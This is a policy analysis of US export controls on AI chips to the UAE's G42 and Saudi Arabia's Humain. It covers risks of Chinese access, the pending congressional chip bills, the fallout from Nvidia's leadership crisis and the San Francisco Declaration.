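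**Connected hardware and software.** US export rules mostly govern where American products go, not what a buyer connects them to. Axios reported that both the UAE and Saudi Arabia rely on telecommunications networks built by Huawei and other Chinese companies. Compromised network equipment could give an intruder a way into the systems connected to it, although supplying the equipment does not in itself give a company use of the GPUs, and encryption can stop it from reading the traffic. An operator without licence conditions may have no obligation under US export rules to keep such equipment away from its chips, and nobody can confirm whether it has done so without inspecting the site.

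### What is known about G42's break with China

US officials had reasons to ask about G42's links to Chinese companies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, signed an agreement with BGI Genomics, a Chinese company that the US Defense Department blacklisted over its military links. Xiao had also signed a deal with Huawei while running another Emirati company. Dent and Grant Rumley described these links in a November 2024 Washington Institute policy note.

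In January 2024 Representative Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China, alleged that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies that supported China's military. He also asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on its Entity List. The company consistently denied that Chinese companies had access to its proprietary information, and the department later licensed G42's chip imports.

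G42 had already announced a change of course before Gallagher's letter. Xiao said in December 2023 that the company "cannot work with both sides". Its investment arm said in February 2024 that it had sold all its investments in China, and Microsoft invested in G42 in April.

G42's divestment from China was less complete than it sounded. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, would take over G42's Chinese holdings. Lunate also answers to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, so the investments would stay within his network. This may not matter much for the security of G42's data centers, because owning shares in a Chinese company does not give that company access to them. It matters more as evidence of intent, because the people who control G42 had not separated themselves from China when the company did.

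Microsoft's investment gave its president, Brad Smith, a seat on G42's board. An American director can see G42's strategy and probably its largest contracts, but would not normally know which customers are running jobs on a particular cluster. Microsoft seems to have had its own doubts, since Politico reported in July 2024 that the company intended to scale back its plans to share sensitive technology with G42.

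The physical safeguards are more impressive. According to a Semafor report that Dent and Rumley cite, the UAE built new data centers with Western hardware before G42 began receiving Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. It also removed parts with Chinese ties from older data centers, installed military-grade encryption and barred Chinese nationals from the new buildings. It then hired US government contractors to inspect the defenses.

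That inspection is probably the best outside evidence in G42's favor, because the inspectors had professional reasons to be strict. But the UAE hired them, no detailed findings are public, and they looked at data centers that existed in 2024. Most of G42's future chips will go into Stargate UAE, which had not opened by late November 2026.

Congress has had less success checking for itself. In July 2024 a delegation from the House committee on China visited the region to discuss technology, but its meetings in the UAE were cancelled at the last moment at the request of the Emirati ambassador in Washington. Nobody has published an independent test of G42's new monitoring system.

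Outsiders can be fairly confident that G42 gave up its most visible Chinese partners and took costly steps to protect its first advanced chips, but they cannot confirm who its customers ultimately work for. G42 could make this easier to check by letting an auditor chosen by the US government publish a summary of its findings.

### Saudi Arabia's Chinese partners

Saudi Arabia has not announced a break like G42's. At a technology conference in Riyadh in September 2026, Humain presented several partnerships with American companies, including one with the cloud company Together AI for a 250 MW data center. Saudi companies also announced deals with Chinese companies that week, which Dent listed for The Washington Institute. Some of these Chinese deals could matter much more for US chips than others.

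| Chinese partner | Deal | Possible route to US computing power |
|---|---|---|
| BytePlus, part of TikTok's owner ByteDance | Cloud infrastructure with the Saudi telecom company Mobily | Yes, if the cloud uses advanced US chips |
| Tencent Cloud | A finance contract | Unlikely if Tencent is only selling its own cloud services |
| MiniMax, an AI developer | An Arabic-language model based on its platform | Only if MiniMax can use the Saudi company's chips |
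| Lenovo | Laptop production | None apparent |

The MiniMax deal deserves the most attention because the news report Dent links to names Humain itself as the model's developer. Running a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in Riyadh does not by itself give anyone in China computing power. If Humain's own staff downloaded and adapted the model, MiniMax gained publicity and perhaps a fee. The deal could fall under the November rule if MiniMax's engineers trained the model on Humain's GPUs, but there is no public evidence that they did.

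Dent also worries that such deals could lead US technology to help spread Chinese models, norms and practices. That would reduce American influence, and it could happen even if every chip in the kingdom were secure. The November rule does not prevent this, so US officials would need to decide whether they want export controls to do so.

Chinese companies were established in the Gulf long before Humain existed. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centers and telecom networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). This infrastructure was still running in June 2026, after some Gulf AI companies had turned to American suppliers. Since 2023 the Chinese companies have needed a US licence to put advanced chips in those data centers, which gives them a reason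 to rent computing power from Gulf companies instead.

Humain may have good safeguards, but it has given outsiders much less evidence of them than G42 has. Dent writes that Washington will want proof that Saudi officials can protect their data centers and cloud services, and that their continued work with Chinese companies makes this harder to prove. For now the potential loss is small, since Humain's public cloud is still tiny. BIS also has more power over Humain than over G42, because it can ask for evidence before approving the next shipment.

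### Has any diversion from a Gulf data center been documented?

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a case in which China obtained US chips, or illegally used them, through a data center in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Dent describes Washington's fears. Leber and colleagues wrote that the July rule may make it easier for China to use US chips in the Gulf, but did not report that it had. The Megaspeed investigation concerns a company in Singapore.

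A more specific suspicion concerns a reported technology transfer involving Huawei. In October 2025, Burnham (2025), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called for a stronger intelligence review of the transfer. He also wanted the administration to consider suspending further transfers to the UAE and revoking existing export licences. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department instead authorized chips for G42. The report, if true, would damage the UAE's credibility, but it is not evidence that a Chinese company has used GPUs in a Gulf data center.

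In November, BIS imposed new licence requirements on five countries that it considered unusually likely to divert chips. None was in the Gulf, according to Morrison Foerster's summary of the rule. The omission means little for Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which already needed licences. For the UAE, it suggests that BIS either saw a lower risk or did not want to reverse its decision of four months earlier.

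The absence of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. The Gulf had few advanced chips until recently, so there was little to divert. Renting computing power to a Chinese customer was also generally legal before 19 November unless a licence forbade it, so an operator that rented legally would have had no violation to report. The next two years will be a much better test, with tens of thousands of GPUs in use and a rule against large rentals to Chinese customers.

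### The case for trusting the partnerships

The UAE mainly replies that its protected data centers are separate from anything Chinese, and it also points to the audits in its security rules. If the audits are as thorough as officials describe, they address much of the concern about contractors and connected equipment. They are less convincing on cloud tenants, because an auditor who confirms that the locks and servers are in order may still not know who is behind a customer.

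Another answer is to have American companies run most of the chips. The UAE's 2025 preliminary agreement would have given G42 only 20% of the 500,000 chips a year and left the rest to US companies operating there, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. US officials can question and punish an American operator more easily than G42, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. Amazon and Microsoft also have long experience defending large clouds, though they too have to work out who owns their customers. But the July rule does not include the 80–20 split, so G42 can import more than 20% of the chips.

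Supporters also warn that too much suspicion would drive the Gulf toward Chinese suppliers. The Middle East Institute argues that if Washington turns away willing partners, China will quickly take its place. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also calls China a viable alternative for both countries. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that the US opportunity may not last, because China is improving its chips and expanding its cloud services abroad, perhaps faster than US institutions can adapt.

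This warning is less serious for data centers built for American companies. Most of the announced capacity in both countries is for tenants such as OpenAI and xAI, which would not move into a data center full of Huawei chips, so Abu Dhabi cannot replace Nvidia with Huawei and keep Stargate UAE. A ministry that wants an Arabic chatbot has more freedom. It could run a free Chinese model on Chinese hardware, and might accept slower chips in return for fewer conditions. In 2024 Dent and Rumley described Huawei's chips as less powerful, less reliable and heavier users of electricity, but that assessment may be out of date.

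Generous treatment also probably would not end Gulf ties with China. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich expected the Gulf states to keep hedging between Washington and Beijing. The UAE and China were close economic partners at the time and had military ties. If he is right, US officials can realistically choose only how strict the conditions on the Gulf's use of American chips are, and Chinese companies will be present either way.

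### Dent's remedies

In September, Dent proposed phased access for Saudi Arabia, subject to end-use monitoring, cybersecurity requirements and enforceable limits on Chinese access. She also wanted Washington to agree common security and export standards with Riyadh and Abu Dhabi.

End-use monitoring addresses the right problem, because access through cloud tenants is the hardest route to verify. G42 says it already monitors every workload, so making this compulsory should add little burden. But G42's system cannot detect whether an authorized customer is really working for someone else, so an investigator still has to check who owns a customer before approving it. Dent rightly adds in her November essay that US officials need to oversee the people who can use the computing power as well as the systems.

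Cybersecurity requirements would address the risks from contractors and connected equipment. They seem practical, since the UAE took most of the obvious steps in 2024 to get a first supply of H100s. Saudi Arabia could do the same in Humain's new buildings. Neither country could quickly replace its national telecom network, so a sensible requirement would focus on isolating the data centers from it. A ban on Chinese nationals is a cruder measure, because nationality is a poor guide to who might steal a model and the ban would not cover contractors from other countries.

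Enforceable limits on Chinese access are the hardest to get. In Saudi Arabia, BIS can write them into each licence and refuse the next one if Humain breaks them. In the UAE, it gave up that power in July for approved buyers. In September, Dent described the July decision as a controlled upgrade with security requirements and suggested a similar path for Riyadh. But her own terms are stricter than the arrangement she offered as a model. If Washington applied them only to Saudi Arabia, Humain could fairly complain that it was being held to a higher standard than its richer competitor. The obvious time to correct this is April 2027, when G42 has to ask for its approval to continue. BIS could also add conditions earlier, or Congress could require some of the monitoring through the chip-tracking bills it is considering.

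Common Gulf standards would remove that complaint and stop customers from choosing the country with laxer rules, but they may take a while. Israel, the UAE and Qatar were deepening their AI cooperation with Washington in November, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), but Saudi Arabia was apparently not part of that group.

None of these conditions seems harsh enough to drive Abu Dhabi or Riyadh to China. They would add some cost and delay to data centers that depend on American tenants anyway. The proposals in the 2024 policy note carry more risk. Dent and Rumley suggested using chip exports to make Gulf states screen Chinese investment in sensitive areas, or to limit Chinese ties with their sovereign wealth funds. Such terms would have covered the transfer of G42's holdings to Lunate, which data center inspections could not have caught. But they would also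 affect the Gulf states' wider relations with China, one of their most important economic partners. A government that accepts cameras in a server room may still refuse to let Washington approve its investments.

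## Bills in Congress to tighten chip exports

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act restricts chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act requires checks on where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act restricts the machines that make chips. All three target China. None would add a licence requirement for an ordinary shipment to G42 or Humain, and the AI Overwatch Act might remove one for American companies in Saudi Arabia.

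### The AI Overwatch Act

In December 2025, when the Trump administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to tighten chip exports. House Republicans wanted Congress to oversee AI chip exports much as it oversees arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

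The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require a licence to export AI chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to send each application to Congress at least 30 days before approving it, and certify that the buyer would not help those countries' armed forces and that American customers would not run short of chips. Congress could block the sale by passing a resolution within those 30 days. The bill would also cancel existing licences for these buyers and ban new ones until the administration gives Congress a strategy on China's access to chips.

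Mast proposed a tougher version for the House defense bill in June 2026. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), bans selling these buyers any data center GPU with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more. It would block the GB300, which has a TPP of about 60,000, but Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800. The version that leaders later agreed on bans sales of chips of the GB300's generation for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

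These restrictions would not apply to G42 or Humain. The June version lets the secretary of state add countries from Group D:5, but neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is in that group.

Faisal reports that the agreed version also covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers, which would affect G42 and Humain as companies that rent out chips. BIS's November rule already requires a licence for large rentals of this kind, so the bill might change little for them at first. But if it became law, BIS could not relax it without Congress, as it can its own rule.

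A less noticed part of Mast's bill would loosen controls. An American company that BIS designated a "trusted United States person" could send AI chips to most countries without the usual licence if it kept owning and controlling them. The company would also have to meet security standards, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and limit ownership by investors from China and the other listed countries to 10%.

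This exemption would matter most in Saudi Arabia. Amazon needs a licence to send GPUs to its AI Zone in Riyadh, but would not need one as a trusted company. xAI could also benefit if it owned the chips in its Saudi data center instead of using Humain's. Humain would still need licences for its own chips. In the UAE, the eight approved US companies already have a similar exemption. G42 could not easily qualify even if it became a US company, because it would need at least as much computing power in the United States as it has in Abu Dhabi.

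The June version would also require BIS to consider extending the exemption to allied countries, defined as those in Country Group A on 1 January 2026. The UAE joined that group six months later, so it would not qualify. Faisal does not mention the exemption when describing the agreed version, so negotiators may have dropped it.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, proposed the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Its sponsors were responding to reports that smugglers were getting controlled chips into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

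The first draft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require a way of verifying the location of advanced chips. An August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allows a year and applies the requirement to chips going to any foreign country, so it would cover G42's chips even though G42 does not currently need a licence to import them.

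One way to verify a chip's location is to have it answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 km away:

10 milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond = 1,000 km

That response would rule out China, which is more than 2,000 km from Abu Dhabi, but not southern Iran, which is just across the Gulf. To rule out southern Iran, inspectors would need faster responses or several servers.

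Companies may not have to use location tracking. A July 2025 U.S. House draft also allowed periodic on-site audits and certifications by an American company that all the chips were accounted for. Faisal reports that the agreed version allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

G42 and Humain would probably find the bill easy to accept, because G42's monitoring system and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software should already be able to produce much of the evidence. The bill would restore a little of the oversight of G42 that ended when BIS stopped requiring licences in July, but it would not reveal who was renting a chip.

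### The MATCH Act

The third bill, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), concerns chipmaking equipment. US agencies would have 60 days to list the machines that China and a few other countries cannot produce in volume at a comparable standard. Allies that make such machines would then have until day 150 to adopt controls matching US controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. If they did not, the United States would extend its own controls to their exports. The bill also aims to cut off factories belonging to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

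The bill's main foreign targets are the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission, instead of facing an outright ban.

The MATCH Act would not change the rules for shipping GPUs to G42 or Humain, since neither makes chips, but it could weaken their bargaining position. If Huawei's factories cannot buy or repair equipment, Huawei will have fewer AI chips to sell abroad, and a Gulf government's threat to buy Chinese chips will be less credible.

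Beijing could also retaliate. In July, it denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If it restricted materials that chipmakers need, Nvidia's deliveries could slow everywhere, including the Gulf.

| Bill | Main target | Shipment to G42 | Shipment to Humain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | AI chips sold or rented to Chinese companies | No new licence | No new licence; some American tenants might no longer need one |
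| Chip Security Act | AI chips exported to any country | Location or inventory checks | Location or inventory checks |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking equipment in China | No direct effect | No direct effect |

### How the bills got into the defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defense policy for the year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers like to attach measures to it that might never get a separate vote.

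The chip bills had made considerable progress before the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, and AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by 15 July, Senate leaders planned to include both bills and the AI Overwatch Act in a package of amendments to their version of the NDAA. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican behind the Senate's AI Overwatch Act, announced that day that he had secured its inclusion (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)).

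Measures in a draft bill can still be removed. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to remove Banks's earlier Gain AI Act from the defense bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to strip or soften the new measures too.

The scandal made that lobbying much harder. On 10 November, two days before Huang resigned, lawmakers and advocates said Congress had become more likely to act, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). That week Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass the three bills. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for the defense bill to include chip controls, Hancock reported.

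Moolenaar and Schumer already supported tighter export controls. Moolenaar was an original cosponsor of both the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, and Schumer had cosponsored the Senate's MATCH Act when it was introduced. House Speaker Mike Johnson's remark on 12 November that there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China is better evidence of a shift than their support, because the speaker largely controls what the House votes on. Chinese AI shares fell the next day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China's Access to Some Nvidia Chips in Doubt as Curbs Gain Traction* (2026).

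According to Faisal, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed was Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee handles export controls. Scott approved adding all three bills to the defense bill on 3 December, shortly before questioning Huang at the committee's hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a more cautious report from Politico, which said Scott had "signaled" support for the first time.

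Huang had been back at Nvidia for ten days by then, so the push for the bills clearly did not depend on his absence. It is harder to say whether the bills needed the scandal, since they already had broad support in July. But few lawmakers would have wanted to do Nvidia a favor in November, so the scandal probably protected the bills from the kind of late removal that ended the Gain AI Act.

As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defense bill. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it. He could veto the whole bill, but Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of an earlier defense bill.

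### The objections

Nvidia has little current revenue at stake. Sales of less advanced chips in China brought in $2.4 billion last quarter, about 2% of its total revenue, and it has stopped selling the H200 there. If the bills passed, Nvidia would mainly lose the chance to return to the Chinese market. Huang has long argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban encourages them to build their own. Mast's bill would require an official assessment of whether China would cut back its own chip program if it could buy American chips.

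At the 3 December hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill. He asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" If Nvidia has dropped its opposition, the timing suggests that it cares more about repairing its reputation than about sales it is no longer making.

*Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the advocacy group Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argues that building location checks into chips would give attackers a new way into the systems that use them. The worry is fair if every exported chip would have to carry the feature, because one flaw could affect all of them. It is much less serious if a company can comply by letting an auditor count its racks. Nvidia has also weakened the objection by requiring new foreign cloud customers to run its own tracking software.

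Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three bills and wants the location checks, arguing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to. The sponsors of the MATCH Act say it would close gaps in controls on chipmaking equipment (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026)).

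The White House has another reason to dislike such bills, because each would limit its freedom to offer chips in negotiations, as it has done extensively in the Gulf.

### Who would decide on Gulf shipments

Congress has limited direct power over Gulf chip deals, as one of Hancock's sources noted. The Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign trade, but Congress chose to hand most decisions on sensitive exports to the executive through laws such as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can take some of that power back, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the MATCH Act Congress's first major attempt to write export controls into law. ChinaTalk expects the result to be almost impossible to change, but that seems too strong because the bill, as introduced in the House, would expire after five years.

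The AI Overwatch Act would go furthest, because it would give lawmakers a say over individual licences. Their power would be limited, since a resolution to block a sale would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. The June version of the bill also dropped the fast-track procedure for votes on blocking chip sales. Congress would review only licences for buyers linked to China and the other listed countries, so Humain's next licence would not come before it.

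The Chip Security Act would let BIS keep making licensing decisions but add a condition that BIS could not waive just to accommodate a Gulf partner.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027, which could matter more to the Gulf than any of the three bills. Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, are in line to chair those committees, which oversee export controls. Both wrote to the Commerce Department in August to question the UAE's exemption. As chairs they could hold hearings, subpoena officials and demand the unpublished security conditions in Humain's licence.

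A Democratic majority could not end the UAE's exemption on its own, because Trump would have to sign the law. But it could attach conditions on Gulf exports to next year's defense bill, which is much harder to veto. It could also make it politically damaging for the administration to renew G42's approval in April, three months after the new Congress convenes. If the three chip bills are unexpectedly dropped from this year's defense bill, they will expire with the current Congress on 3 January. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, but with Democrats setting the agenda.

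## What analysts expected for Gulf deals and what happened

While Huang was away, most analysts who commented on the Gulf expected Nvidia's existing deals to survive and new ones to come more slowly. By early December 2026, there were no publicly known cancellations or delays of Gulf orders because of the crisis, and no publicly known large new orders. This fits the forecasts, but so little was due to happen in those weeks that the record would look the same if the crisis had made no difference.

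### The forecasters and their interests

Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026) gave the earliest and vaguest forecast. It warned on the day of the resignation that the fallout for the region "could have significant consequences", which almost any later event would confirm. Six days later, Hancock quoted two think-tank researchers, Mohammed Soliman and Sam Winter-Levy, who were much more specific. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National published its own analysis on 19 November, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026) quoted two analysts, Irina Tsukerman and Linda Sui, and summarized their views.

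The National's *Gulf business leaders rally behind Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that two Gulf businessmen, Hussain Sajwani and Prince Khaled bin Alwaleed, already thought losing Huang would be a mistake. The article appeared on 12 November and described the board as still weighing his future. Their support may have come too late, since EconoTimes reports that, according to Nvidia's filing, the board accepted his resignation on 11 November.

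| Speaker | Position | Known interest |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammed Soliman | Senior fellow, Middle East Institute | Has argued for chip sales to the Gulf; Gulf governments have donated to his institute |
| Sam Winter-Levy | Senior fellow, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Co-wrote a critique of the July 2026 UAE rule |
| Irina Tsukerman | Geopolitical analyst | None publicly known |
| Linda Sui | Founder of the research firm Smart Analytics Global | Sells market research |
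| Hussain Sajwani | Founder of the Dubai property developer Damac | Damac builds data centers and has pledged $20 billion for sites in the United States |
| Prince Khaled bin Alwaleed | Saudi investor | Runs a venture capital firm; his father's company, Kingdom Holding, has invested in xAI |

The businessmen had the most to lose from a fall in AI investment, so their support for Huang is weak evidence that the Gulf needed him. Soliman and Winter-Levy deserve more weight because they made similar forecasts even though they disagree about whether the United States should sell the Gulf so many chips. The National also has an interest, because its owner is an investment company controlled by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice president.

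### Huang's personal relationships

All four analysts thought Nvidia would lose something in the Gulf without Huang, or that a change of leader could slow its business there. Soliman told Hancock that the overall direction would not change, but "losing him as the main driver takes something off the table". Winter-Levy thought Huang's personal relationships with Gulf leaders would be hard to replace quickly. Sui expected the existing partnerships to remain largely intact, but thought Nvidia would lose momentum in expanding its international influence.

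There was good evidence that Huang gave the region unusual attention. Fortune reported that he mentioned Humain three times on Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, alongside Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the best-known AI start-ups. Humain was about six months old and had hardly any chips. The day before the call, Huang had attended the White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince. An interim chief executive who was also running Nvidia's finances would have had little time for that kind of diplomacy.

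These forecasts were never tested, because they assumed Huang would stay away, and he returned after eleven days. Analysts were wrong about his return. *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game* (Cabral, 2026) reported that they thought it unlikely, four days before the board reinstated him. Their view was reasonable at the time, since Nvidia's chair had just told investors that the board had no plan to reinstate him.

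Gulf governments had valued Huang's ability to argue for their chip sales at the White House and on Capitol Hill. His return did not fully restore that ability. He still has the president's support, but he now goes to Congress to answer questions about smuggling. The day after his reinstatement, Fitzgerald and Combs (2026) noted in *Is Nvidia too big to fail or is Jensen Huang temporarily irreplaceable?* that investigations loomed even as Silicon Valley and Wall Street cheered. A Gulf buyer seeking an export licence in 2027 might therefore prefer a different advocate.

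### Nvidia's strategy toward the Gulf

Winter-Levy's forecast is the easiest to check. He assumed Nvidia would honor its contracts, pay more attention to compliance and to how customers use its chips, and "make fewer splashy announcements of new deals".

The forecast about contracts has held so far. By 19 November, Nvidia had reported no changes to deals because of the resignation, according to EconoTimes, which added that The National had not identified any rescheduled project. No cancellation became public in the following weeks either. But Gulf customers and Nvidia publish very little about their orders, and a supplier that moved a customer down the queue would not announce it.

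Winter-Levy was clearly right about compliance. On 30 November Nvidia announced inspections and security software for new foreign cloud customers. The forecast was easier than it looks, because the board had created its export control committee the day before Hancock's article appeared. He also expected a change of leader to bring the extra caution, but Nvidia went ahead with it after the old leader came back. The investigations are a better explanation for the caution than the brief change of leader.

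His forecast of fewer announcements is still open. There seems to have been no large new deal between Nvidia and a Gulf company from 12 November to 7 December, but such deals were never frequent. Nvidia's biggest Gulf announcements came in May 2025, November 2025 and October 2026, which is three bursts in 18 months, or about one every 180 days:

25 days ÷ 180 days ≈ 0.14 bursts expected

If announcements came at random at that rate, there would be an 87% chance of seeing none in 25 days even if Nvidia's attitude had not changed. The true chance was probably higher, because announcements cluster around state visits and investment forums, and the latest cluster was only a few weeks old. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only after about 18 months without an announcement.

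Some news from those weeks could be mistaken for a new deal. Nexithon Technologies wrote about Humain's state loans on 25 November, but they date from before the resignation and cannot show that lenders shrugged it off. (US newspapers had already started reporting on Huang when the parties signed, which is mild evidence that the early scandal did not frighten a Saudi state lender.)

A problem in the Gulf would not show up in Nvidia's accounts either. On 17 November the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to EconoTimes. That margin is $3.9 billion. All the chips that the Commerce Department authorized for G42 and Humain in November 2025 would cost about $2.5 billion at the price implied by Humain's loan, so Nvidia could lose all those sales in a single quarter and still meet its forecast.

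The forecast does suggest that Nvidia's management expected no general collapse in orders. It is 12% above the previous quarter's revenue, although the new quarter is a week longer:

$115.8 billion ÷ 13 weeks ≈ $8.9 billion a week

$130 billion ÷ 14 weeks ≈ $9.3 billion a week

Weekly revenue would therefore rise by about 4%, compared with 20% the quarter before. Companies often forecast cautiously, and Nvidia may have been short of chips to sell, so the slowdown is not good evidence that customers were pulling back.

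### US export approvals

Hancock said Gulf governments were more worried about Washington than about Nvidia. Tsukerman shared that concern, warning that a leadership change might slow negotiations over computing facilities in the Gulf and make it harder to get Washington's agreement on advanced chips, EconoTimes reported.

Soliman was more confident because "the deals with G42 and Humain sit on government-to-government agreements". That is a good reason to think the deals could survive a new chief executive at Nvidia, but it does not address Tsukerman's worry, because a deal based on an agreement with the US government is more vulnerable to a change in that government's attitude than an ordinary sale is.

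Outsiders cannot tell whether approvals slowed as feared, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not publish pending applications. As far as is publicly known, BIS did not revoke or refuse a Gulf licence in the weeks after the resignation, and did not grant Humain a new one. The UAE's July exemption appears to have remained in force after the November rule. US regulations normally call for a licence decision within 90 days, and that period can pause while officials wait for information. It would therefore have been normal for an exporter that applied on the day Huang resigned to have no answer by early December.

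Washington made at least one large commitment to a Gulf state that month, agreeing to allow Qatar up to 300,000 chips. Officials must have negotiated most of the agreement before the scandal. Individual shipments still need licences, so Qatar's applications will help show whether BIS approves what the administration has agreed to in principle.

### Gulf investments in AI companies

The crisis could also have hurt the Gulf through its investments, a risk that drew much less comment than the risk to its chip supply. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has backed OpenAI and xAI, and Lee reported shortly before the resignation that regional funds were discussing a further OpenAI financing round. Some investors feared that without Huang, Nvidia's investments in AI companies would weaken, leaving those companies with less money to spend on computing.

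Huang's reinstatement lifted Nvidia shares only temporarily, and by 7 December they were back at their lows from before his return. Private companies such as OpenAI have no daily share price, so a fall in their value would show up only when they next raised money. Lower prices would reduce the value of what Gulf funds such as MGX already own but let them buy into the next round more cheaply.

It is therefore hard to call the share price falls in themselves a loss for Gulf AI plans. Those plans would be in danger if OpenAI or xAI could no longer raise enough money to rent the data centers that G42 and Humain are building for them. Nothing made public by early December indicates that either company had given up space in the Gulf, or that the crisis had ended OpenAI's talks with Abu Dhabi's funds.

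### Gulf reactions after Huang's return

Gulf governments seem to have made no prominent public comment on the reinstatement. Praising Huang would have meant taking sides in an American political fight, shortly before Democrats who had questioned the UAE's exemption took control of Congress. Criticizing the reinstatement would have offended their main supplier and a president who had just claimed credit for bringing him back.

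In the local press, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggested on 26 November that the turmoil at Nvidia and uncertainty over US policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. The National's analysts had feared nearly the opposite a week earlier.

The optimistic view makes more sense for the buildings than for the chips inside them. If a cloud company comes to doubt that it can build on schedule in the United States, land and power in Abu Dhabi become more attractive. But the Gulf data centers would need chips from the same troubled supplier and permission from the same unpredictable government. American companies with a UAE exemption could benefit most.

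### The San Francisco Declaration

On Sunday 15 November, three days after Huang resigned, the UAE and Qatar signed an AI agreement with the United States. Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain also signed it, at a meeting in San Francisco convened by Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state who had praised G42's monitoring system in February. Despite this wider membership, Al-Monitor presented the agreement as the UAE, Qatar and Israel deepening regional cooperation with Washington.

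The agreement is part of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to finished chips. The first members signed a declaration of principles in Washington in December 2025, and Qatar and the UAE joined the following month. The State Department says the new text gives members "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

The baseline is a shared definition of what the countries should protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two categories:

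- Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capacity that could give a hostile country a military, intelligence or economic advantage if it stole or illicitly acquired them. AI chips fit this description easily.
- Critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and essential services, such as ports, energy networks and communications.

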